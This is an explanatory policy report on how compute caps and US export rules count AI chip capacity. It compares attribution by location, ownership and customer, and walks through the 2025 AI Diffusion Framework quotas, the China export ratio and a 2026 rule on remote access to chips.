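# Counting rules for compute caps: capacity located abroad or held by allied providers

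## What a compute cap counts, and to whom capacity can be attributed

A compute cap limits the computing power that a state or company may use to train an artificial intelligence model, or may hold or operate in total. Every cap contains a counting rule, which sets what counts, in what unit, and toward whose total. This rule is easy to write for a company that runs its own machines at home, but much harder for a data centre located in one country, owned by a firm from another and used by a customer in a third.

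No compute cap between states appears to be in force, but governments have faced similar counting questions in related fields. US export rules have counted AI chips by country, company and customer. Arms control negotiators argued for years over weapons that a state kept on another's soil or that its ally owned.

### Chips, data centres and rented computing

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the work of training or running a model. Chips are usually compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Developers of the largest models use tens of thousands of such chips at once in data centres, which have the power, cooling and fast networking the chips need to work together on one job. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that many developers rent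 data-centre capacity because building their own costs so much up front.

In cloud rental, a customer pays for time on someone else's chips and sends the work over the internet, possibly from another continent. This is normal even for leading developers. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), an estimate of who uses the world's AI chips by the research institute Epoch AI. The two developers rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

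People who want to limit AI often focus on computing power because it is physical. Chips are made in a few factories and housed in buildings that inspectors can visit, whereas code can be copied freely. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their narrow supply chain over searching for secret data centres. They also use the size of a training run as a proxy for the risk from the resulting model, but warn that it is only sometimes a good one. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and a future agreement might have to cover the computing used to refine or run a model after its main training.

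### Training runs and installed capacity

A cap can apply to two quite different quantities. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into one model, so a cap on it works like a limit on the length of a journey. Deployed capacity is the computing power of installed chips, whatever they are doing, and a cap on it is closer to a limit on how many vehicles someone may own. Four numbers connect the two:

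training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Take 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, and suppose that they run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation:

10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

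An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilisation, can still set an upper bound on the compute used by assuming 100 percent utilisation, which here gives about 7.7 × 10²⁵. Scher and Thiergart describe a related method, compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

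A cap on chips and a cap on compute per run cannot substitute for each other. A thousand H100s could complete the same run in 900 days and a hundred thousand could do it in nine, so a limit on chips mostly limits speed. A limit per run doesn't restrict the number of runs. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with computing power equivalent to a million H100s could carry out dozens of runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

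Negotiators who capped installed chips to slow the training of new models would also limit a great deal of other computing. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and development and serving its users. Google and Meta also use AI chips to run the systems that select advertisements and posts.

Chips differ in speed, so a cap on capacity needs a common unit. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS being the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls:

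TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers performs 990 trillion operations per second, which multiplied by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, so its TPP stays the same. Dividing TPP by the bit length gives trillions of operations per second, the figure used in the formula for a training run.

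Researchers more often use the H100 equivalent. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents, or about 36 billion TPP. In November 2026, BIS set a threshold of 12 million TPP for computing that foreign data centres supply to Chinese and certain other companies, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026 (*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, The Decoder, 2026), so the threshold is about one twenty-thousandth of the world's stock.

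Both units are based on the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, but chips with the same peak can perform differently in use. BIS implicitly acknowledged this in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on some chip exports to China and set a ceiling on memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data) as well as TPP.

Negotiators would also have to settle when a chip starts to count. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the manufacturer books the sale, at which point a chip may only have reached a firm that assembles servers. It may not be running in a data centre until weeks or months later. Because the industry is growing so fast, the total counted under a cap on the same day would differ noticeably depending on whether the cap covered chips sold or chips running.

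### One data centre, five states

A hypothetical campus in Indonesia has 100,000 H100 equivalents. A Japanese company owns the buildings and the chips, an American company supplied the chips, a French company operates the site, and a Chinese company rents all of the computing power. Each part of this arrangement is ordinary. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 chips from a Japanese cloud provider.

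| Counting rule | Whose total the campus enters | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| By location | Indonesia | How many chips stand on the site |
| By ownership | Japan | Where the owner's ultimate parent company has its headquarters |
| By user | China | Who the customer is, and how much it rents |
| Pooled | The shared limit of a group of allies, if the campus falls to one of them | Who belongs to the group, and one of the three facts above |

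Counting by location is the easiest rule to check. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections immediately, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras, provided the host lets them in.

Counting by ownership attributes capacity to the company that owns it, wherever the chips are. US regulators already use a similar test. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an application to export advanced chips to a firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China faces a presumption of denial, even if the firm itself is elsewhere. Ownership can be unclear, however. Epoch AI says it attributes chips "informally" because outside investors or property developers co-own some data centres, often through companies that exist only for that purpose.

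Counting by user attributes capacity to the home state of the company that uses it. Cloud providers already hold most of the evidence this requires. Heim and colleagues note that providers could probably work out how much computing a customer consumed from billing records and basic technical data they already have. Finding out who the customer really is seems harder. Tan lists shell companies, disguised internet addresses and work split among several sites as ways around such checks.

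A count by user also needs a rule for who qualifies as a user. A firm that rents chips to train its own model plainly does, but about a billion people use OpenAI's products, and nobody would assign OpenAI's chips to states according to where those people live. Heim and colleagues' definition of compute providers offers a workable distinction. It includes services that give the customer flexible use of the hardware and excludes those that only offer access to a finished model. Tan's account of South-East Asia suggests that a count by user would be fairly stable, since Chinese customers there have reserved much of the capacity for five to seven years.

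Under pooled counting, several allied states share one limit, but they still need one of the other rules to decide which capacity counts toward it. If Japan, France and the United States shared a limit, the Indonesian campus would count toward it if capacity were attributed by ownership, but not if it were attributed by location.

The French operator and the American chip supplier do not appear in any of these totals, though both have some control over the campus. An operator keeps the records and can cut off a customer. The supplier's government can attach conditions to the export of the chips, and Tan notes that BIS has had this power over foreign clouds for some time. Because control and attribution are separate, a treaty could count the campus toward one state's total while relying on another state to enforce the limit.

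Under international law, several governments can claim authority over the same data centre at once, without a rule that settles which claim prevails. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out two principles on which a state may base such a claim, territory and nationality, the second of which covers a state's own companies when they act abroad. Overlapping claims are harder to accommodate in a set of national totals. If Indonesia and Japan both include the campus in their totals, the same chips are counted twice, and if each government attributes the campus to the other, they are not counted at all.

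### Uniform limits and national quotas

Some caps can be applied and enforced without deciding whose capacity was used. Suppose that a treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁶ operations, anywhere and by anyone. A run of twice that size is a violation whether the chips are in Texas or on Java, and whoever pays for them. Somebody still has to decide whether work at several linked sites counts as one run, which is a real difficulty for the AI treaties that researchers have proposed, and some government has to stop the run.

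A national quota requires attributing compute to states. If one state may hold 5 million H100 equivalents and another 3 million, nobody can tell whether either is complying until every data centre is assigned to a state. Both uniform rules and national quotas can limit either training or capacity. For example, a rule that no single site may hold more than 100,000 chips is a uniform limit on capacity, and a yearly national allowance of training operations is a quota on training.

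### Why the choice of rule divides negotiators

Under a quota each state would like its own total to come out small, and the rules treat different states very differently.

The United States hosts about 54 percent of the world's computing capacity, according to an estimate by the market analysts Synergy Research Group, cited by Richardson and colleagues. Counting by ownership would raise its share. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. The two figures cover different kinds of hardware, so the difference between them does not measure American capacity abroad. More direct evidence comes from Richardson and colleagues' data on 775 projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48 percent of these by investment value, and 56 percent among projects with a reported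 AI purpose. The data mix planned sites with existing ones, stop in 2024, and lack a known operator for 36 percent of the value. They also cover operators, who may not be the owners. Even so, they strongly suggest that counting by location would favor the United States, because much of its companies' foreign capacity would count toward the host countries' totals.

Location and ownership should give China similar totals, because Epoch AI thinks that most chips belonging to Chinese companies are probably in China. Both rules leave out what Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting by user would add that capacity to China's total and remove from the American total whatever American clouds rent to foreigners. Of the ownership and user rules, China should therefore prefer the first and the United States the second, because those rules would give them lower totals. Rentals within a country hardly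 affect these totals. For example, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and the part of that capacity located in the United States and owned by American companies counts toward the American total under any of the rules.

Host states also have reasons to object to counting by location. The Indonesian campus would use up Indonesia's quota for the benefit of a Chinese customer, and Indonesia would presumably either demand a larger quota or turn such projects away. A rival of the United States would also worry that American companies could keep building in any allied country with room under its own limit. The rival's obvious response would be to demand pooled counting for the whole alliance, much as Soviet negotiators wanted American nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe to count in the strategic arms talks of the 1970s.

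All of this assumes that the quotas are already fixed. If negotiators instead set them as a percentage of the capacity each state holds on the day of signature, the United States could raise its quota by claiming its companies' data centres abroad that day. It would then have an incentive to disown them afterwards so that they didn't count against the quota.

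## US quotas on AI chips by country and by company, 2025–2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US government published something close to a worldwide set of computing quotas. Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for favored buyers and quotas for most of the others. The framework was a unilateral export rule, and BIS never enforced it. Who owned the chips in a foreign data centre, and whether BIS had approved that owner, would have determined whose total the data centre counted toward.

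BIS wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and a few allied countries, while other countries could still buy chips for less advanced work. BIS pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in countries without controls. A rule that covered only exports to China would have missed those purchases.

### Three groups of countries

The framework sorted countries into three groups, usually called tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. A company in one of these places could generally import chips without a licence or quota, as long as its ultimate parent was also headquartered in the top tier. It had to certify, among other things, that it wouldn't rent companies from outside the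 tier enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would by default refuse licences for these destinations and for their companies' operations abroad. All other countries, including India, Indonesia, Poland and Switzerland, formed the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of countries under quota at about 120.

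### The country quota and what stayed outside it

Each middle-tier country received the same quota, 790 million TPP in total for 2025 through 2027, which equals 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP per chip. A government that gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its quota as much as doubled, to about 100,000 H100s. India and Malta started with the same quota, which suggests that BIS based it on the size of cluster it was worried about rather than on each economy's needs.

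BIS described the quota as a limit on the "installed base", but it planned to count only the TPP of chips it had licensed to each destination since the start of 2025. Chips that had arrived earlier would not count, nor would any that needed no American licence, so a country with a large existing stock had the same quota available as one with none. BIS would subtract chips that failed or that the owner moved or sold. It would count a chip when it approved the licence, which might be months before anyone used the chip. To stop buyers from reserving quota they might never use, BIS required a purchase order with each application and planned to limit most licences to one year.

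Slower chips were exempt too. The quota covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip packed that performance into a small enough area. Chips that only passed through a country's factories and warehouses on their way to a customer did not count either, but the exporter had to record how many entered and left each facility.

The exemption for small orders left a larger gap in the country quotas. Each recipient in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Since BIS counted only licensed chips, these imports would not have appeared in the country's total. The allowance applied to the ultimate parent company that owned the chips, so a firm could not multiply it by setting up subsidiaries. But there was no limit on the number of unrelated recipients. If ten companies in one country had used the full allowance in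 each of the three years, they would have imported a total of 807 million TPP, slightly more than the country's entire quota.

In one case, BIS also let chips count against the operator's allowance instead of the owner's. A recipient from a top-tier country could count a small order against the allowance of a different company that was going to operate the chips. An American cloud firm could thus own chips in several data centres in middle-tier countries and count some of them against each local operator's allowance.

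### Approved companies and their separate totals

The country quota mattered most for companies without approved status. BIS offered two kinds of approval to companies that met its security standards, each with its own limit.

A company approved as a national operator (a "National Validated End User" in BIS's terms) received an allowance for one country. The allowance began at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and rose every quarter until it reached 5,064 million TPP, about 320,000 H100s, in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep each company's cluster roughly 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. An operator needed a separate approval, with its own allowance, for each additional country.

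A company from the top tier could instead become a global operator (a "Universal Validated End User"), with a single approval covering data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. It could place no more than 25 percent of its worldwide AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. An American operator also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States, while a Japanese operator had no such requirement for Japan.

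An approved company's chips did not use up the host country's quota. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company without approval, whose licensed chips count against the host country's quota. Once the company becomes a national operator, it has its own allowance and its chips no longer count against the country's. Exports to global operators do not count against the country's quota either.

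| Chips in a middle-tier country | Whose total they enter | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed to a company without approval | The host country | 50,000 H100s for 2025–2027, or up to 100,000 with assurances |
| Small orders | The recipient's ultimate parent | About 1,700 H100s a year |
| Owned by an approved national operator | That company, in that country | From 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027 |
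| Owned by an approved global operator | That company, worldwide | 7 percent of its total in one country, 25 percent in the whole tier |

BIS therefore set no ceiling on the computing power that a middle-tier country could host. Five approved national operators could together have installed 1.6 million H100s in one country by 2027, and unapproved companies could still have used the country's whole quota of 50,000. BIS counted each licensed chip toward either the country's quota or a company's, so no chip was counted twice. Under the 1999 revision of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, by contrast, one tank could count toward both a national and a territorial ceiling.

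The limits on the Indonesian campus from the previous section, with 100,000 H100 equivalents and a Japanese owner, depended heavily on the owner's status. If the owner had no approval, the campus would have needed twice Indonesia's basic quota. As a national operator, the owner could have filled the site by the last quarter of 2025, when the allowance passed 100,000 H100s. As a global operator, it would have needed about 1.43 million H100 equivalents worldwide for the campus to make up no more than 7 percent of its total.

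BIS's licensing policy also contained a conflict. BIS would refuse applications for chips going to a middle-tier country once that country's quota was full, but applications from companies headquartered in the top tier had a presumption of approval. Both rules applied to an unapproved American firm building in Indonesia, and BIS did not specify which one prevailed. Any licence the firm received would have counted toward Indonesia's quota, because BIS totalled licences by destination.

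### What counts as a company's own computing power

A percentage limit depends on the total it is measured against. In its conditions for approved operators, BIS defined a global operator's total as the combined TPP of all chips above the performance threshold that "are owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". This included chips in the operator's home country. The definition covered chips by performance, regardless of manufacturer, so Google's own processors would have counted toward its total in the same way as Nvidia's.

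The definition does not mention leasing. Read literally, it includes chips that a company owns and rents to customers, and leaves out those it rents from somebody else. BIS's instructions for applicants support this reading, since BIS told the owner of the chips to apply even if other parties own the data centre, guard it or use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware, would have had very small totals under this definition. It is less clear how partners in a joint venture should have divided chips they owned together.

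For example, an American cloud firm with global approval and 1 million H100 equivalents (15.8 billion TPP) would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in the middle tier, but only 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use the full amount. The remaining 250,000 could go to allies such as Japan or Germany. If the firm placed 70,000 in Indonesia, they would not count against Indonesia's basic quota of 50,000.

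Now suppose that the firm wants 100,000 in Indonesia. Its worldwide total has to satisfy

100,000 ÷ total ≤ 0.07, so total ≥ 1,428,571

The 30,000 new chips in Indonesia bring the total to 1,030,000, so the firm must also add about 399,000 elsewhere. If its American share was exactly half, at least 214,000 of those must be in the United States. Under the percentage limits, a company could still grow abroad, but only if it also invested much more at home and in allied countries.

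If the firm had instead rented 100,000 H100 equivalents from an Indonesian owner, its own total would have stayed at 1 million and its Indonesian share at 7 percent. If BIS had also counted rented capacity, the share would have been 170,000 out of 1.1 million, or about 15 percent. The rented chips would still have counted toward either the Indonesian owner's allowance or the country quota, but the firm could have used far more computing power in Indonesia than was counted in its 7 percent share.

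A company that mainly wanted to build in one country would eventually have had more room there as a national operator than as a global one, unless it owned more than about 4.6 million H100 equivalents. Above that size, the global operator's limit of 7 percent of its total would have exceeded the national operator's limit of 320,000. BIS said that companies from outside the bottom tier could apply for national status "with certain limitations", but they would have had to seek approval country by country and give BIS a list of their customers twice a year.

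BIS regulated users with prohibitions instead of quotas. Without its permission, an approved operator could not use more than roughly 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model in the middle tier, or rent out computing for such a run to a company from outside the top tier. Renting out chips to run existing models remained legal. The Chinese tenant of the Indonesian campus therefore could not have trained a model of that size there, but its rental would not have counted toward any Chinese total.

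Checking compliance would have relied heavily on the companies' own reports. On 1 February and 1 August each year, approved operators had to report their chips to BIS facility by facility, including any that were in transit, had failed or had been sold. BIS tied the 50 percent rule for American firms to these dates. It set no measurement date for the 25 and 7 percent limits, so a company could have exceeded them without exporting anything, as its old chips at home wore out.

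### Objections, and the end of the framework

Oracle, an American company that rents out data-centre capacity worldwide, criticised the rule before it was published. Its executive Ken Glueck argued in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) that BIS would shrink the market open to American suppliers and hand it to Chinese ones. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a similar prediction in *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025).

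BIS's counting method gives this objection some support, since a country that had filled its quota could still buy chips that needed no American licence. How much that mattered depended on whether Chinese manufacturers had chips to spare. Oracle was also in a better position than the country quotas suggest, because as an American company it could apply for global approval and stay outside them. However, approval was expensive because applicants had to meet the US government's security standards for its most sensitive unclassified cloud services and show that they no longer depended on Chinese equipment for certain parts of their supply chains.

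Partner governments objected mainly to the tiers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although all 27 belong to a single market. On the day of the announcement, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern and said that buying American chips without limits was in the interest of both sides. The split was awkward for a count by location, because a Polish company could use a data centre in Germany over the internet about as easily as one in Warsaw.

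Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the framework. In *Securing America's Compute Advantage* (2025), it argued that chip controls protect an American lead and that smuggling was a serious problem. It wanted BIS to lower the allowance for small orders and to let middle-tier countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments. Lowering the allowance addresses a real weakness, because ten buyers could import as much in small orders as their country's whole quota. Allowing more chips through agreements would have made the quotas depend even more on negotiation.

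The Trump administration sided with the critics. Two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department claimed that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

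The text nevertheless stayed in the federal regulations for at least another 15 months. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) described the existing rule as unenforced but not yet formally rescinded. The percentages were still in the copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a website for importers, checked in late August.

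Because nobody had to comply with the rule, there is no record of how companies would have reported their chips or whether BIS could have caught false reports. BIS set up a public table to show how much of its quota each country had used, but last updated it on 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

### The 50 percent ratio for exports to China

By January 2026 the same agency was counting in a very different way. It had until then presumptively refused to license advanced chips for China. Under its new policy, BIS would consider applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the computing speed of an H100 but more memory. One condition was a ratio. For each product, exports to China and Macau could not exceed half of what customers in the United States had received for use there:

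TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

BIS describes the ratio in terms of shipments in its introduction to the rule, but the binding text uses TPP. Both measures give the same ratio as long as every unit of a product has the same TPP, and BIS defines the product by its technical specifications. The US side of the ratio is a cumulative total from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application.

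If American customers had received 1 million H200s, up to 500,000 more, or about 7.9 billion TPP, could go to China, provided that BIS granted the licences. That is ten times India's three-year quota under the abandoned framework. BIS also requires the exporter to show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. Chips sent to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

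The ratio is easier to administer than the framework's percentages because a manufacturer already knows where it ships its products. But it counts chips by location on both sides, regardless of who owns them. If an American company installs 200,000 H200s in Malaysia, they do not raise the ceiling for China, even though the company can use them from California. The same chips in Texas would raise it by 100,000, probably even if the owner rented them to foreign customers, since BIS did not explain whether a chip operated from abroad is still "for end use in the United States".

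The official ratio leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. If they had 500,000 H200s at home and rented another 300,000 in South-East Asia, they could use 800,000, or 80 percent of the American figure, but the official ratio would still be 50 percent. BIS's separate policy against exports to Chinese-owned firms abroad does not prevent such rentals when the data centre's owner is Japanese or Indonesian.

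The ratio also excludes all other chips, including China's domestic production and the faster chips that American companies have installed since the H200, so it cannot show how the two countries' total capacities compare. Old shipments still count in full, so an H200 that an American data centre scrapped last year supports half an export to China, just as one still running does.

BIS requires exporters to list any customers from China, Russia and six other places who will rent the exported chips remotely. It uses the names to screen for forbidden customers, such as military ones, and they don't affect the ratio.

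## The November 2026 US rule that counts rented computing power by customer

By the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent them from data centres in other countries. To limit such rentals, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a US licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

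The rule counts by user, unlike the 2025 quotas and the ratio for exports to China. But it is a unilateral licensing threshold, not an agreed cap. China has accepted no limit, BIS can license rentals of any size, and Chinese companies face no ceiling on what they may rent worldwide. BIS formally rescinded the 2025 quotas in the same document.

### Renting chips that Chinese companies could not buy

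In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became four of the ten largest importers of these chips. But import figures can't show who used the chips, since some went to local customers and smugglers probably took others on to China.

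Estimates of the scale are rough. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast episode from January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024. He attributed a lot of it to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. These spoken estimates are almost two years old, and a gigawatt of capacity doesn't translate directly into a number of AI chips. The deals Tan describes, such as Tencent's with a Japanese provider, are better evidence but cover only a small part of the market.

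Establishing where a particular model was trained is even harder. There is a US claim that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. Moonshot seems to depend on foreign data centres. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on them more than other Chinese developers do. An unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations made a similar point. Neither statement confirms that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand.

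### The threshold in chips

An H100's exact TPP is 15,832, so a data centre can rent at most 757 H100s to restricted companies without crossing the threshold. It takes fewer newer chips to cross it. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or five racks of 72, are enough.

The known rentals were much larger. The Shanghai start-up used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If these were B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, they totaled about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 chips would total almost 20 times the threshold even if they were no faster than H100s.

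The threshold is also low for training. At the same utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 1,200 days to complete the training run from the first section, which took 10,000 H100s 90 days. BIS wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. The 2025 framework, by contrast, still allowed approved operators to rent out chips to run existing models.

However, a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of twenty unconnected data centres, 15,000 in total, without crossing the threshold at any of them. These would be poorly suited to a single large training run, because the chips have to exchange data quickly, but the company could use them for experiments or to serve customers. A national quota counted by user would include all 15,000 in China's total.

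It isn't settled whether the 12 million TPP limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the limit as applying to computing power for a single company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), also from a law firm, refers to companies in the plural and concludes that BIS has not clearly resolved the point.

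Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have access to 14.2 million. A cautious operator would add up the three companies' computing power. It would then also have to add a Chinese customer's chips to a Russian customer's, which makes sense for a licensing threshold but not for a quota that belongs to one state.

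### Which customers count as Chinese

BIS looks at where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese. BIS had applied the same test to chip purchases since November 2023, and confirmed it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

In January 2025 BIS moved the requirement into a different part of its regulations, as part of the quota framework that it declined to enforce four months later. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), this left companies unsure whether the older test had lapsed too, until BIS confirmed that it had not.

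A customer falls under the rule if either its own headquarters or its parent's meets the test. Read literally, the rule covers a French group's subsidiary that has its own headquarters in Shanghai. BIS only needs to know whether a customer is restricted, so this causes it no counting problem. But if a treaty applied the same test to every state, the subsidiary's computing power would count toward both China's total and France's.

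A Chinese company might try to escape the test by spinning off a business and headquartering it elsewhere. Partly to catch such restructurings, BIS expects data centres to check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control as well. These checks should therefore identify a Singaporean start-up with a large Chinese shareholder, even if it is unclear whether its rentals count toward the threshold.

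BIS also counts computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company, which extends the rule to intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reads this as covering a data centre whose unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to one.

The part about providing models could reach very far. Suppose a French developer rents 1,000 H100s in Germany and sells access to its model to many companies, including a bank in Shanghai. The developer chooses what the chips do, and the bank would not be a user of the hardware under the definition of compute providers that Heim and colleagues use. Under BIS's approach, however, at least some of the chips might be working "for" the bank. If all 1,000 counted, one small customer would put the German data centre over the threshold. If only the bank's share counted, the data centre would almost certainly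 be under it, but somebody would have to measure that share.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems because it considers them less of a security threat. These systems select products, advertisements or posts for users based on information such as their past purchases and searches. A data centre that relies on the exception must report this to BIS, and systems that include generative models don't qualify, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

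The exception keeps a good deal of ordinary commercial computing out of the count, but it makes the count harder to check. Billing records can show that a Chinese retailer rented 2,000 H100s, but not whether it used them to recommend products or to train a language model. The retailer could also switch from one to the other without renting more.

### Two sites with 500 H100s each

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centres". Suppose a Chinese company rents every chip at two sites in Japan, each with 500 H100s.

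| | Calculation | TPP counted | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sites | 500 × 15,832, for each site | 7,916,000 | No |
| Linked sites | 1,000 × 15,832 | 15,832,000 | Yes |

The company rents the same number of chips in both cases, but BIS requires a licence only if the sites are linked. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the definition as facilities connected by physical or digital networks that enable them to work together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The operator doesn't need to have laid its own cable between them. But almost every data centre is connected to the internet, so a connection alone can hardly be enough.

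Lawyers summarise the definition in slightly different ways. In Katten's version, sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads *or* replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator sends a nightly backup from one Japanese site to the other but never splits a computing job between them, the sites might be linked under Katten's wording because they replicate data, but probably not if the definition requires all three functions.

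Counting is also difficult when only some customers are restricted. If the Chinese company rents one linked site and a French company rents the other, the Chinese company seems to have access to only 500 H100s. But if the operator's software sends each customer's jobs to whichever site has free chips, the Chinese company could arguably use all 1,000. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

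An operator can therefore get back under the threshold by disconnecting its sites, while the Chinese customer keeps all 1,000 chips. Disconnecting the sites serves BIS's purpose to some extent, because two disconnected sites are less useful for one large training run. But it doesn't reduce the total computing power that Chinese companies rent. The proposed AI treaties that limit training runs face a related problem when work is split across several sites.

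The definition is also hard to apply when the two sites belong to different companies. If a Chinese developer rents 500 H100s from a Malaysian operator and 500 from a Thai one, and connects them with its own software, the operators might not know about each other. Even if BIS regarded such sites as linked, it would have to compare both operators' records to discover the arrangement.

### Five countries, and data centres in the United States

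BIS added a second licence requirement, based on location. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion from these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. BIS also threatened measures such as import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. A separate licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates.

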